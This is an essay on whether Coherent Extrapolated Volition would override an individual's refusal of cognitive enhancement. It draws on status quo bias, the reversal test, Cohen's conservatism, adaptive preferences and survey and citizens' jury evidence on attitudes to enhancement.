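Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, describes transhumanism as a movement that advocates using technology to transform the human organism radically. Its ultimate goal is for people to become "posthuman", with physical, mental and emotional capacities so different from ours that they are no longer clearly human. Porter notes that transhumanists also claim to inherit humanist values, including personal autonomy. A transhumanist could therefore want the upgrade for himself and still defend Ruth's right to refuse it. To show that CEV threatens her, a critic needs to show that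 the procedure itself contains transhumanist values, in addition to its author holding them.

Yudkowsky's own hopes are easy to find. He wishes that people didn't age and die, and he imagines a future of perhaps octillions of lives in which "stars and galaxies become our cities". He traces his interest in volition-based AI to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software. But he mentions aging only as an example of a background rule, and he argues for leaving such rules out of the initial dynamic. He also advises humanity to "take it sloooow" after the Singularity, the point at which machines surpass human intelligence, and jokingly calls himself a "neanderthal conservative".

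The definition of "thought faster" is stronger evidence, because it is part of the procedure. Yudkowsky includes extra neurons, where an author wary of enhancement might have stopped at an extra week to think. He therefore treats greater intelligence as a way to find out what a person wants, while Ruth thinks a change this large would alter what she wants. Yudkowsky also hopes that CEV would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". If growing up includes becoming more intelligent, Ruth's refusal looks childish before anyone has examined her reasons.

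An enhanced Ruth could still advise against the upgrade, but the minds giving the advice are the kind that transhumanists hope to become.

The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues that extrapolation would distort people's values by "installing a new cognitive toolkit". One commenter illustrates a related danger by designing a utopia for dogs, in which they become immortal, more intelligent and perfectly egalitarian, and perhaps learn to make art. The commenter points out that this is a human idea of a good future, carelessly applied to animals that want to be the alpha dog and gorge on raw meat. The dogs probably wouldn't complain afterward, but another reader replies that not complaining is different from choosing the change willingly.

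### Which critics address CEV?

The best-known critics of transhumanism in AI are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, they coined the acronym in 2023 for seven ideologies, the first of which is transhumanism. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They believe that racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the AGI movement as a result. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the movement's history, that wouldn't show how a particular extrapolation procedure would treat Ruth.

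Dale Carrico's blog post *The Freedom to Enhance* (2014) is about transhumanist language in general. He objects that words like "enhancement" and "optimal" make contested opinions about how to live sound neutral. He also thinks people who use this language may praise individual choice while proposing policies that treat an unenhanced body as a cost to society. In the comments, he accepts that competent, informed adults should be free to choose safe enhancements, even ones he considers foolish. His view protects both Ruth and a neighbor who wants the upgrade.

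Hibbard (2005) criticizes Yudkowsky's proposal directly in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*. He credits it with no longer relying on undefined words such as "good" and "mistaken", but complains that it discounts politics before the Singularity.

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues object that CEV treats moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that people's best selves would reject. They think many disagreements are permanent and that societies survive by managing conflict. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues call the assumption behind CEV the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". They worry that pursuing a single ideal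 could become coercive by making people who don't fit it seem illegitimate. They also argue that supposedly neutral principles always bring in the moral assumptions of a particular culture.

This applies the general complaint to CEV, and it doesn't depend on whether the assumptions are transhumanist. The criticism about convergence is partly unfair. Yudkowsky hopes that people's extrapolated wishes will agree, but he says the procedure must not force agreement and should fail if humanity turns out not to want anything coherent. The point about neutral principles is harder to answer, because someone still has to decide which minds the system consults when it looks for agreement.

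### Could the procedure correct its designers?

Yudkowsky denies that he is building his own ideals into a machine. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he writes that good designers don't build an AI that values "a bag of things that the programmers think are good ideas". But he admits in the 2004 paper that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". His main safeguard is to let extrapolated humanity rewrite the procedure, including any part that reflects the programmers' prejudices.

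Review by the extrapolated people would work well against a prejudice they can recognize and reject. If the programmers had favored their own country, for example, billions of extrapolated foreigners would notice and object. The decision to add extra neurons is harder to correct, because the reviewers would already have them.

Yudkowsky also limits how often programmers may start again. If the first design turns out badly, he would allow at least three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6). Going through many designs to find one that especially suited the programmers would be gerrymandering. Three tries give programmers little control over a civilization's whole future, but whether to override Ruth is a yes-or-no question, which takes only one bit. If each design independently had a 50% chance of overriding her, the chance that at least one of three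 would do so is 87.5% (1 − 0.5³), so programmers who wanted that result would probably get it within Yudkowsky's limit.

### Advice for al-Qaeda's programmers

Yudkowsky's more interesting defense is a thought experiment about how to choose the first design. People sometimes asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers built an AI. He expects they would fail technically and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He then imagines exceptionally capable terrorists who have al-Qaeda's morals but fear making a terrible mistake.

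One of them wonders what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Another suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and implement what he finds there, but a third points out that he would never take that advice. They need advice general enough to correct errors a person doesn't know he is making. To persuade him, they would have to show that he would want them to follow the same advice.

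Yudkowsky thinks Muslims who disagree with him would tell him to distrust his present opinions and instead extrapolate a version of himself who knew more, thought faster and had grown up further with humanity. They would also tell him to include the whole world, because they fear his mistakes run too deep for extrapolating him alone to correct. They can't ask him to include only Muslims, since he would refuse. Each side can hope that extrapolated humanity will eventually agree with it.

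At the end of the story, the two sides agree only on how to ask the question and still expect different answers. Leibo and colleagues (2024) misread this as both sides discovering that they share a single extrapolated volition. The limited agreement makes the argument more plausible, because enemies often accept a common procedure while disagreeing about everything else.

However, these terrorists are unusual, because Yudkowsky supposes that they have studied evolutionary psychology and Bayesian decision theory and share his fear of being wrong. Leibo and colleagues argue that standards for good reasoning also vary between communities. Someone who thinks wisdom comes from prayer or obedience might not agree that a faster thinker is a better judge.

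The test may even count against the extra neurons. If the other programmers shared Ruth's attachment to ordinary human limits, they would probably advise Yudkowsky to correct people's factual mistakes and give them time to think, and he would give them the same advice. But they would also ask him not to consult minds larger than any human's, and he might call that rule a prejudice. If the aim is to find advice that both sides can accept, more knowledge and more time qualify, but the extra neurons remain in dispute.

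Yudkowsky also uses the terrorists to explain why he won't write a bill of rights into the first version. They would object that he was taking over the world. That objection seems right for most of the rights an American would list, but a right to refuse changes to one's own mind might be an exception. Yudkowsky is an atheist, so the terrorists would have good reason to fear that his machine would remove their faith, just as he would have good reason to fear that theirs would convert him. Each side might give up the power to change the other's minds in return for the same protection.

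### Doing nothing is also a choice

A defender of extrapolation can reply that a machine that follows people's present wishes is not neutral either. Those wishes come from upbringing, advertising, fear and historical accident, and a powerful machine could make them permanent. A preference for the status quo may also be a bias. Designers who leave out the extra neurons are assuming that minds of the present human size are good enough to judge the upgrade.

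The alternative that Leibo and colleagues proposed in 2025 also contains values. They would let communities shape the AI systems they use, and would divide authority among users, companies and regulators so that no single group dominates. Someone who thinks one religion should govern everybody would not consider this neutral. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that they are choosing a starting assumption, and defend it as more practical.

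The general complaint is correct, but it applies to every option, including leaving people alone, and that doesn't make them equally objectionable. Leaving Ruth alone relies on the view that her present decision deserves respect, and she can still accept the upgrade next year. Overriding her means altering her mind on the basis of a view she disputes about which minds judge best.

### Ruth under three procedures

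Running Ruth's case through several procedures would show how much the designers' choice matters. One could add only facts, another could add facts and intelligence, and a third could have her reflect within her community. CEV already includes some social reflection, because it extrapolates people who have "grown up farther together". But "together" means with all of humanity, not just Ruth's community, and Yudkowsky thinks the system might leave out some social influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television.

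| Procedure | False belief about her memories | Attachment to ordinary limits | Objection to having her desires remade | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | Corrected | Remains if she values the limits for their own sake | Remains | Declines |
| Facts and intelligence | Corrected | May fade | May fade | Accepts, as the system predicted |
| Reflection in a community that prizes ordinary life | Corrected if the community trusts the evidence | Probably grows | Probably remains | Declines |
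| Reflection in a community where most people have upgraded | Corrected | Probably fades | May fade | May accept |

The community procedure gives two answers because the designers still have to decide which community is Ruth's. She might belong to a congregation that prizes ordinary life while working in a profession where nearly everyone has upgraded. Communities can also be wrong. Leibo and colleagues (2024) point out that people once considered slavery appropriate, so a community's approval doesn't by itself make its influence on Ruth good.

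If a different woman refused only because of the false belief about her memories, the choice of procedure would matter little unless her community rejected the evidence.

Ruth's answer changes with the procedure. If the designers choose the procedure that adds intelligence, they can't defend that choice by pointing out that the resulting Ruth accepts the upgrade, because a different procedure would have produced a Ruth who declines. They need to justify trusting the more intelligent Ruth over the others without assuming that greater intelligence is an improvement for her.

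## Is refusing enhancement a bias that clearer thinking would remove?

Designers who want to trust the more intelligent Ruth could argue that her ordinary self refuses enhancement because of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer something because it is what one already has. If so, an idealization procedure could remove the bias along with her false belief about her memories, and the designers wouldn't need to assume that greater intelligence is an improvement.

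In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that status quo bias lies behind much of the opposition to human enhancement. They count a preference for the status quo as biased only when it is irrational, which they admit is hard to prove. In one experiment they describe, researchers randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar, then let them trade. About 90% kept what they had, although roughly half should have preferred the other gift. But the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which would not be irrational.

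Fondness is less likely to explain the results of a study of electricity customers in California, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% wanted to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% wanted to keep their less reliable service and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

### Would less intelligence be better?

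Some people expect a general rise in human intelligence to do more harm than good, perhaps because smarter people would get bored sooner or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test checks whether status quo bias is influencing this judgment:

1. Someone judges that raising a parameter, here human intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask her whether lowering it would have good consequences.
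3. If she thinks that lowering it would also be bad, she is committed to the view that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction makes things worse.
4. She then has to explain why the present level happens to be the best one nearby.
5. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The fourth step relies on local optima being rare. If intelligence could take any of a wide range of values, it would be quite a coincidence for humanity to be at one of the few local optima. The test shifts the burden of proof to objectors, who can sometimes meet it. For example, making everyone four inches taller would mean replacing clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious benefit, so someone can reasonably oppose it without wanting everyone to be shorter.

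Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to defend the present level of intelligence. The first is evolutionary fit. Natural selection has probably given humans a good ratio of heart size to body size, and perhaps it has also given them a good level of intelligence. They reply that modern life makes different demands on the mind than the savanna did. Large brains also had drawbacks that matter less now, such as needing extra food and making childbirth more dangerous. In any case, evolution favors traits that help people reproduce, which aren't always the traits that make their lives better.

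An objector could also appeal to transition costs, which may be a good reason for the United States not to adopt the metric system. Schools would have to rewrite their curricula for smarter children, but only once, and the benefits would be permanent. A third defense is that enhancement risks unforeseen harms. Bostrom and Ord answer that there could also be unforeseen benefits, and imagine a tribe of Australopithecus debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans, unable to foresee literature or music.

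The last defense appeals to moral views on which what matters is benefiting people who exist or will exist anyway. A radical enhancement might fail to do that, because it might replace someone with a different person. Bostrom and Ord think this does little to defend the present level of intelligence against small changes. Practically everyone agrees that it would be foolish to eat lead paint and become a little less intelligent, so it is hard to see why becoming a little more intelligent would be bad. Bostrom and Ord concede that very large enhancements are "more problematic", but point out that children also change profoundly as they mature, and nobody thinks growing up is bad for them.

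### Poison in the water

Their double reversal test is meant to deal with all four defenses at once. A chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, so people take it. Years later, the chemical starts to disappear. The scores here are invented:

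| Stage | Effect of the poison | Effect of the therapy | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Poisoned and untreated | −10 | 0 | 90 |
| Poisoned and treated | −10 | +10 | 100 |
| After the poison fades | 0 | +10 | 110 |

If people do nothing, they will end up at 110, and it would seem absurd to poison the reservoir again to keep everyone at 100. Someone who thinks 110 is a good result in this story has little reason to think it would be a bad result if people took the therapy without any accident. The difficulties of moving to 110 and the risks of living there are nearly the same either way.

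The example is persuasive partly because harm is the only way back to 100. When discussing height, Bostrom and Ord accept that people who took growth hormone to counter a shrinking factor might reasonably stop once the factor disappeared. If the gene therapy were a daily pill, a person who liked her old mind could stop taking it as the poison faded. Many people would probably keep taking the pill, which supports Bostrom and Ord's conclusion, but stopping would not be absurd in the way that poisoning a reservoir is.

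### Ruth takes the test

Bostrom and Ord are mainly concerned with how enhancement affects society, but they say the test also applies to a person's decisions about her own interests. Ruth's belief that the procedure would destroy her memories is an argument about the harm the procedure would do. If it were true, it would easily pass the test, because she can object to losing her memories without showing that her present intelligence is optimal.

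Ruth's attachment to ordinary human limits explains why she would refuse the memory upgrade, which would take her past them, but not why she would refuse an improvement within them. Suppose she has an average memory. She wouldn't want a worse one, because she would lose abilities she uses every day, and the same reasoning suggests she would welcome a slightly better one. Ruth can accept this, since even a memory as good as the best unenhanced person's would be within the limits she values. If she refused such an improvement, she would need another reason, and it would be fair to suspect status quo bias.

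Ruth's objection to having her desires remade holds up better against the reversal test. A large fall in intelligence would probably remake her desires as thoroughly as a large rise, so she can oppose both for the same reason, without claiming that her present level is the best. Bostrom and Ord's concession about very large enhancements also applies here. They add that the test is less decisive for any large change, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. Their comparison with children is a reasonable challenge, but children haven't yet formed most of the adult commitments that Ruth is afraid of losing.

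Even if all of Ruth's reasons failed the test, it wouldn't follow that a system may enhance her. The test challenges an argument about which level of intelligence has the best consequences. Bostrom and Ord explicitly leave room for side constraints, limits on action that nobody may trade off against the goal being pursued, and mention respect for individual autonomy as an important one. Ruth would have to answer the test if she were arguing that ordinary intelligence is best for humanity, but she can turn down an operation on her own brain without winning that argument.

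### Replacing Job's children

Preferring what exists may also be rational in itself. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) calls any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo a "bias", but argues that some of these preferences are fully rational. Others look indefensible. If a genie offered to make Britain drive on the right, with no cost or confusion, the current practice of driving on the left wouldn't seem to be a reason to refuse.

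In the biblical story of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives him ten more children and twice as many animals as before. Nebel thinks Job still has reason to regret the exchange, because new children don't make up for the loss of the first ones.

Nebel draws on the political philosopher G. A. Cohen. The abstract of Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) describes a bias in favor of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen distinguishes valuing a thing as the particular thing it is from valuing it because of its special relation to oneself. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the first with Michelangelo's *David*. On Cohen's view, we should keep *David* even if the sculptor could destroy it and use its rare material to make a still more beautiful *Eve*. Their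 example of the second is a bride who keeps her wedding dress though she could have a finer one.

Cohen applied this to human beings. He wrote that he wouldn't want genetic manipulation to eliminate all our bad features, such as envy. He suspected that these traits are part of what makes humans the particular creatures we cherish. He gave a further reason to preserve human beings as they are, which is that "they are us".

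Nebel uses Cohen's principle to answer the reversal test. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence can say that either change would damage something valuable that already exists, such as our present ways of life. They don't need to show that evolution happened to stop at the best level, because if it had stopped somewhere else, they would have had reason to preserve what existed there instead. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, since the benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh the damage.

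The principle fits well when applied to one person, Ruth. An enhanced Ruth might have better desires by some standard, but the present Ruth could regard them much as Job regards his new children. Pugh and colleagues accept that an imposed improvement could ignore the value a person places on her own flawed nature. They consider this objection narrow because liberal defenders of enhancement normally want people to be free to choose it. The objection applies to Ruth because overriding her refusal would force enhancement on her.

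Cohen's principle can also support some enhancements. Normal aging destroys capacities that people value, and Pugh and colleagues argue that a treatment to prevent this would conserve them. Danaher goes further in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, arguing that enhancement may be essential for maintaining our current values. Even a change that adds something new can respect what is already there. Pugh and colleagues use Cohen's example of All Souls College in Oxford, which has added plumbing and electricity over the centuries and is still recognizably All Souls. A glass tower in the middle of its main quad would not respect the existing college in this way. A modest aid to Ruth's memory might be like the plumbing, but an upgrade that replaced her desires would be more like the tower.

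Critics doubt that existing things deserve this special treatment. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2008) agrees that nobody would want to swap their loved ones for better relationships with strangers, but takes this as evidence that love distorts people's preferences. It considers the distortion fortunate but not strictly rational, and objects to Cohen turning it into a principle. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass, 2021) argues that historical significance can explain many of Cohen's cases. For example, *David* may be worth keeping because of its history, which a new statue would lack.

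Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, offers a simpler explanation: people become attached to the things in their lives, and severing an attachment hurts. This gives Ruth a reason to refuse, but if the pain is all that matters, a superintelligence might be able to remove that reason by painlessly removing her attachment. Cohen's and Nebel's versions support her refusal better, because on their view she would still have lost something valuable.

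### Is Ruth calling the grapes sour?

Ruth may instead refuse because she has learned to like what she was stuck with. Philosophers call preferences that people adjust to their limited options "adaptive preferences". The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. Nebel discusses Amartya Sen's examples of the hopeless beggar and the dominated housewife, whose desires may shrink to fit their situations. The housewife's contentment doesn't show that domination is good for her. A critic could add that humans learned to praise their limits because they had no way past them.

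Ruth, however, can have the upgrade. If her attachment to an ordinary life were only a way of coping with having no alternative, the offer should have weakened it. Her preference could still be an adaptation, because a preference can outlast the conditions that produced it. But many worthwhile preferences also began as adjustments to circumstances, so that origin alone doesn't discredit hers.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey proposes the stricter rule that which of two lives is better for a person shouldn't depend on which is more likely to happen. His example is Erin, who wanted to be a great dancer, failed after years of trying, and trained herself to prefer painting. Dorsey thinks her new preference doesn't make painting the better life for her. Nebel replies that his own actual attitudes seem relevant to whether he would be better off as a decent philosopher or a great basketball player.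 To become the athlete, he would need more athletic ambition and less love of philosophy, and under Dorsey's rule he would have to ignore how much he loves philosophy now. Ruth would likewise have to ignore her present loves when judging a life that might not include them.

On Nebel's account, domination itself gives the housewife strong reasons not to want it, however she came to accept it. If ordinary intelligence were similarly bad for Ruth, her contentment would carry little weight. But critics would first have to show that it is bad for her, and calling her preference adaptive doesn't show that. The comfort of being content doesn't show that she is right, either. Martha Nussbaum observes that a short child may be better off giving up the dream of becoming the world's best basketball player. Nebel agrees, but points out that a preference can be good to have even if the thing preferred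 isn't the better option.

Serene Khader's account of adaptive preferences, developed in work on women's empowerment, sets a clearer threshold. It covers preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and likely to change under better ones. People with ordinary memories can flourish, so Ruth's refusal doesn't seem to qualify unless the standard for basic flourishing rises as upgrades spread. Enoch's "False Consciousness for Liberals" (2020) focuses on how injustice can undermine a person's autonomy by shaping her preferences. Nobody wronged Ruth by leaving her with an ordinary human brain. The worry would be much more serious if she had grown up hearing that upgrades were not for people like her.

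Disability scholars have good reason to be suspicious of outsiders who make this diagnosis. Others often dismiss disabled people's reports that they are satisfied with their lives as adaptation. Elizabeth Barnes objects in "Disability and Adaptive Preference" (2009) that this dismissal assumes what it needs to prove, that disability makes a life worse. Nebel adds that a disability can lead someone to projects and relationships she values, and that she may reasonably judge her life from the perspective they give her. An enhanced observer might see Ruth's ordinary memory as a disability and make the same mistake about her.

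### Evidence from experiments

Experiments could help to show whether refusals of enhancement come from bias. In *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement*, Caviola, Mannino and colleagues (2014) identify seven biases that might distort these judgments, but the article is theoretical and reports no experiment. Besides status quo bias, they discuss omission bias, which makes harm from acting seem worse than equal harm from doing nothing, and a preference for whatever seems natural. They also consider biases in favor of enhancement, such as excessive optimism, but suspect that biases against it are more common. *Biases in bioethics* lists an error on the side of enthusiasm, "progress bias", alongside status quo bias.

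Caviola and colleagues suggest checking for bias directly by teaching people the reversal test and seeing whether their attitudes to enhancement change. If they do, bias was probably involved. But the researchers also say that biases alone can't show that an objection is unsound, and that people aren't irrational to prefer the status quo if, on reflection, they consciously and stably value it for its own sake. By that standard, Ruth's attachment isn't a bias if it survives careful thought.

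*Preferences for psychological enhancements* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports the best-known experiments on what people refuse to enhance. Its four studies measured young, healthy people's willingness to take drugs that would improve their own mental traits, but did not test whether refusing is a bias. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones such as concentration. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), participants rated 19 traits, with reflexes and rote memory as the least fundamental and empathy and kindness as the most. Their most common concern was authenticity.

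A general bias against change doesn't easily explain this pattern, because both kinds of drug would change the status quo. The participants, like Ruth, seem to have cared about which parts of themselves would change. They might readily accept a drug for her memory and still share her worry about her desires.

However, the reluctance was easy to shift. When advertising taglines described a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people became more interested in changing fundamental traits and no longer preferred to enhance less fundamental ones. If a tagline can do this, some refusals are probably not very stable. But the tagline may also have changed what people thought the drug would do, since letting someone be herself is different from making her someone else. To find out whether Ruth's objection is only a response to wording, someone would have to vary the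 description without changing what it says about her desires.

A larger and more recent experiment offers some evidence that many refusals are not ordinary bias. Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, surveyed 5,556 American adults in October 2025. Each read about one technology, with randomly chosen details. Some descriptions presented it as restoring a capacity to a typical level, and others as raising it beyond that level. About 53% of respondents said they would adopt the technology they read about. Presenting it as enhancement rather than restoration lowered that share by about five percentage points, the same drop as when a 1% risk of side effects changed from mild and temporary to severe and lasting.

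In the scenarios about health and productivity, people who declined could say what benefit would change their minds, up to ten extra years of healthy life or a doubled salary. They could also say that no benefit would be enough, as about 28% of all respondents in those scenarios did. Absolute refusal was about nine percentage points more common when the technology went beyond typical levels, but only about 3.5 points more common when it had severe side effects. Immordino and colleagues read this as a sign of a protected value, one that people won't trade for any amount of something else. Those who refused absolutely were much more likely to write about moral boundaries and human nature.

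This reading is plausible because loss aversion, a common source of status quo bias, only makes losses count for more, so a large enough gain should still outweigh them. But the evidence is indirect. Survey respondents lose nothing by refusing every possible benefit, and some might reconsider if they were really offered ten more healthy years. The restorative description of the cognitive technology also mentioned injury and disability, and an unbiased person can think repairing an injury is more important than improving a healthy mind.

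### Could idealization remove the preference?

If Ruth does prefer her present mind partly because it is the one she has, a procedure that gives her more information may not change that preference. Nebel points out that economists have found status quo bias even in people who seemed to have all the relevant information.

Designers could instead add the preference to a list of things the procedure removes. Nebel objects that this assumes the preference is irrational without explaining why. He compares it to telling a heavy coffee drinker that his desire for coffee is irrational because his idealized self is defined as someone who doesn't drink it. If coffee is bad for his health, the designers can point to that. To remove Ruth's preference, they would need a similar reason why her present desires are not worth keeping.

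They would also need a way to tell irrational inertia from reasonable attachment, since both make people favor what already exists. A procedure that removed every such preference might lead Ruth to accept the upgrade, but it would also leave Job satisfied with new children in place of the ones who died.

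## Do information and deliberation change what people think of enhancement?

The prediction that Ruth would accept the upgrade is about what she would think if she knew more and thought longer. Nobody can observe her in that state, but researchers have surveyed people who know more than others about enhancement, and have watched small groups spend days learning about it. If such people usually came to favor enhancement, the prediction would be more plausible.

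Most of this research concerns editing human genes, often in embryos, and some of it covers only the treatment of disease. A voter or a parent thinking about future children faces a different decision from an adult deciding about her own memory, so the results are only indirect evidence about Ruth.

### Where opinion stands

Americans are divided about enhancement, as the survey by Immordino and colleagues showed, and about gene editing in general. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Human Gene Editing* (Renner, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,517 adults. About 61% expected gene editing to be at least somewhat beneficial to society, but only 34% expected it to benefit them personally, so at least a quarter expected it to benefit society but not themselves.

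About 86% also expected at least some risk to society, and 60% agreed that gene editing would cross boundaries "that should never be crossed". These questions don't distinguish enhancement from treatment, so some of the favorable answers probably came from people thinking about inherited diseases.

Earlier surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked about brain chips, which are closer to Ruth's upgrade. UPI (2016) reported that 69% of 4,726 adults were worried about chips that improve thinking, while 34% were enthusiastic. In 2022, Pew's *AI and Human Enhancement* reported that a majority thought such chips would be a bad idea for society.

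Many people seem to share Ruth's attachment to ordinary limits. According to Scientific American, Pew asked people in a 2016 survey about synthetic blood that improves speed, strength and stamina. About 47% considered it appropriate if it raised people to their own peak abilities, but only 28% if it took them far above any known human. About half also said a brain chip would be less acceptable if its effects were permanent.

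Opinion varies even more between countries. *A deliberative public engagement study on heritable human genome editing* (Thaldar, Shozi and colleagues, 2022) cites a Pew study of 20 countries that asked about editing a baby's genes to increase intelligence. In Japan, 86% called this a misuse of technology, while in India 64% supported it. A gap this wide seems unlikely to come mainly from differences in knowledge of genetics.

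### People who know more

In 2017, the communication researcher Dietram Scheufele and colleagues published a survey of 1,600 American adults. Respondents read randomly chosen descriptions of gene editing used either to treat a disease or to enhance a trait such as intelligence. The edits were either germline, which children would inherit, or somatic, which would affect only the person treated. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Attitudes on human genome editing vary, but all agree conversation is necessary* (2017), about 65% supported treatment of either kind, while 39% supported somatic enhancement and 26% supported germline enhancement.

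The survey also included nine factual questions about gene editing. According to *Americans are becoming more open to human genome editing, survey finds* (2017), 32% of people who got none right supported treatment and 19% supported enhancement. Among people who got at least six right, 76% supported treatment and 41% supported enhancement.

This looks like good evidence that knowledge leads people toward enhancement, until we look at the opponents. BioNews adds that a similar share of the high-knowledge group, about 41%, was against enhancement, and that around half of the low-knowledge group was neutral. If both reports describe the same groups, subtraction gives the remaining figures:

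| View of enhancement | Low knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 19% | 41% |
| Neutral | about 50% | about 18% |
| Oppose | about 31% | about 41% |

Better-informed people were more likely to support enhancement and also more likely to oppose it. What they mostly lacked was indifference.

The knowledge may not have caused either view. People who are excited or alarmed by a technology read more about it, and people who trust science may both learn more and approve more. In the survey by Renner and colleagues, views differed more by trust in science than by education. About 46% of people with a high school education or less expected little or no benefit to society, compared with 33% of college graduates. The figure was 60% among people who gave science little authority as a source of knowledge and guidance, and 24% among those who gave it a lot.

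Religion matters too. About 48% of non-Catholic Christians expected little or no benefit, compared with 21% of atheists and agnostics. In Pew's 2016 survey, according to Rappler, 65% of highly religious Americans thought brain chips would meddle with nature and cross a line. Learning how a chip works doesn't answer that objection. Scheufele's team also found less support among people who rely heavily on religious guidance. But we can't infer from a gap between religious and secular people whether the same information would change both groups' views equally.

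### Giving people an explanation

A better test is to give information to some people and withhold it from others. Akatsuka, Hatta and colleagues did this in *Genome editing of human embryos for research purposes* (2023), an online survey of 4,424 Japanese laypeople conducted in May 2019. Before answering, 2,235 of them read an illustrated explanation of gene editing, its purposes, and the difference between germline and somatic edits, while the other 2,189 did not. The two groups scored similarly on scientific literacy.

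The explanation made no significant difference to most answers. The main questions were about research on sperm, eggs, embryos and other cells, though participants also chose from a list of hopes and worries that included enhancement. The result is therefore better evidence of attitudes to gene editing in general than of attitudes to enhancement.

It suggests that we should not expect giving people a leaflet to produce differences as large as those in the American survey. A few minutes of reading is a weak treatment, though, and a longer course might have had an effect. Experiments that vary a technology's advertising tagline, like those of Riis and colleagues, produce larger changes, but they mainly alter how the technology sounds.

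Akatsuka and colleagues also surveyed 98 members of the Japanese Society for Genome Editing. Between 28% and 37% of laypeople, depending on the kind of cell, rejected editing for research whatever its purpose. Fewer than 10% of the researchers did so for each kind of cell except embryos created specifically for research, where about 26% still did. The researchers are among the best-informed people on the subject, but they also chose to work on gene editing, so their knowledge may not fully explain the difference.

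### Four days on a jury

In a citizens' jury, a small group hears from experts, questions them, discusses the issue and makes recommendations. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022) describes a jury of 21 people with personal experience of genetic disease, who met for four days. They discussed whether there were any circumstances in which the government should consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious genetic conditions.

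After two days of evidence, 16 said yes, two said no and three didn't know. On the third and fourth days they voted on a scale from 0 (never) to 10 (the government should be actively debating a change now).

| Position on the scale | Votes on day 3 | Votes on day 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 5 | 13 |
| 6 to 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 4 or 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 3 | 2 | 2 |

The average rose from 7.4 to 8.2, but the number of jurors on each side of the midpoint stayed the same. Supporters became more enthusiastic, and the jury ended with two opponents, just as it had the day before. (The official result was 17 to 4, which apparently counts two people who leaned toward yes among the four.)

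These votes have several weaknesses as evidence of changing minds. The jurors first voted after the experts had spoken, so there is no record of what they thought before they arrived. Some jurors complained that the word "any" made the question leading, and the organizers told them to assume that editing would be perfectly accurate. Only seven jurors had a genetic condition, while most of the others were parents of someone who did. Parents and people living with a condition often disagreed, so a different mix of jurors might have voted differently. The votes also cover only three days, which one juror called an emotional rollercoaster, so they can't show whether the new enthusiasm lasted.

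Above all, the jurors were voting on treatment. They were clear that nobody should use embryo editing for enhancement.

An Australian jury of 23 people, which met in Canberra for four days in June 2021, reached a similar conclusion. Its interim report, quoted in the law blog post *Genome Editing* (2021), found that participants' positions changed substantially and tended toward greater acceptance of genome editing, though much of the original disagreement remained. Participants also wanted more time and more critical witnesses, so the choice of speakers may explain part of the shift. The jury still recommended prohibiting inheritable enhancement and, "for now", non-medical edits that children would not inherit.

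The strongest evidence against a general drift toward enhancement comes from South Africa. Thaldar and colleagues required volunteers to study the subject and get a perfect score on an entrance exam, which some attempted more than 100 times. Thirty people who passed then deliberated online over three evenings. Assuming that gene editing was safe and effective, an overwhelming majority supported using it to prevent genetic conditions and to give children immunity to tuberculosis and HIV, but significant majorities opposed using it for enhancement.

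Most of these participants still said no, even though they understood the technology, had discussed it and had set aside the risk of it going wrong. There was no earlier vote to compare with, so some may have moved toward enhancement without coming to support it. But the result would be surprising if people refused enhancement mainly out of ignorance or fear of side effects.

Deliberation can also make people less keen on a medical technology. In *Involving a Citizens’ Jury in Decisions on Individual Screening for Prostate Cancer*, the share of jurors who considered the screening test useful fell from 71% before they met to 31% afterwards, though only 15 people answered the first time and 13 the second. Screening is not enhancement, but the example suggests that whether people become more or less favourable depends on what they learn.

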